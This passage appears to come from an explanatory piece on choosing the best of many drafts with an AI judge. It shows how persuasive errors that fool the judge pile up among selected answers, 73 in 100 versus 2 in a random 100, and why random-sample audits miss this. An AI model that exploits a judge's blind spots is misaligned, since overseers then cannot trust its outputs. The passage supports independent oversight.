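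Catching those flaws requires a check that doesn't rely on the judge, such as running a program, looking up a fact or asking an expert. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping independent oversight in sensitive areas. Checkers who look only at random drafts can miss how common the flaws are in the answers the model selects. In the earlier example, where 1 draft in 50 contains a persuasive error, a checker would expect to find two bad drafts in a random 100, but 73 bad answers in 100 that the model had selected, each from 64 drafts.
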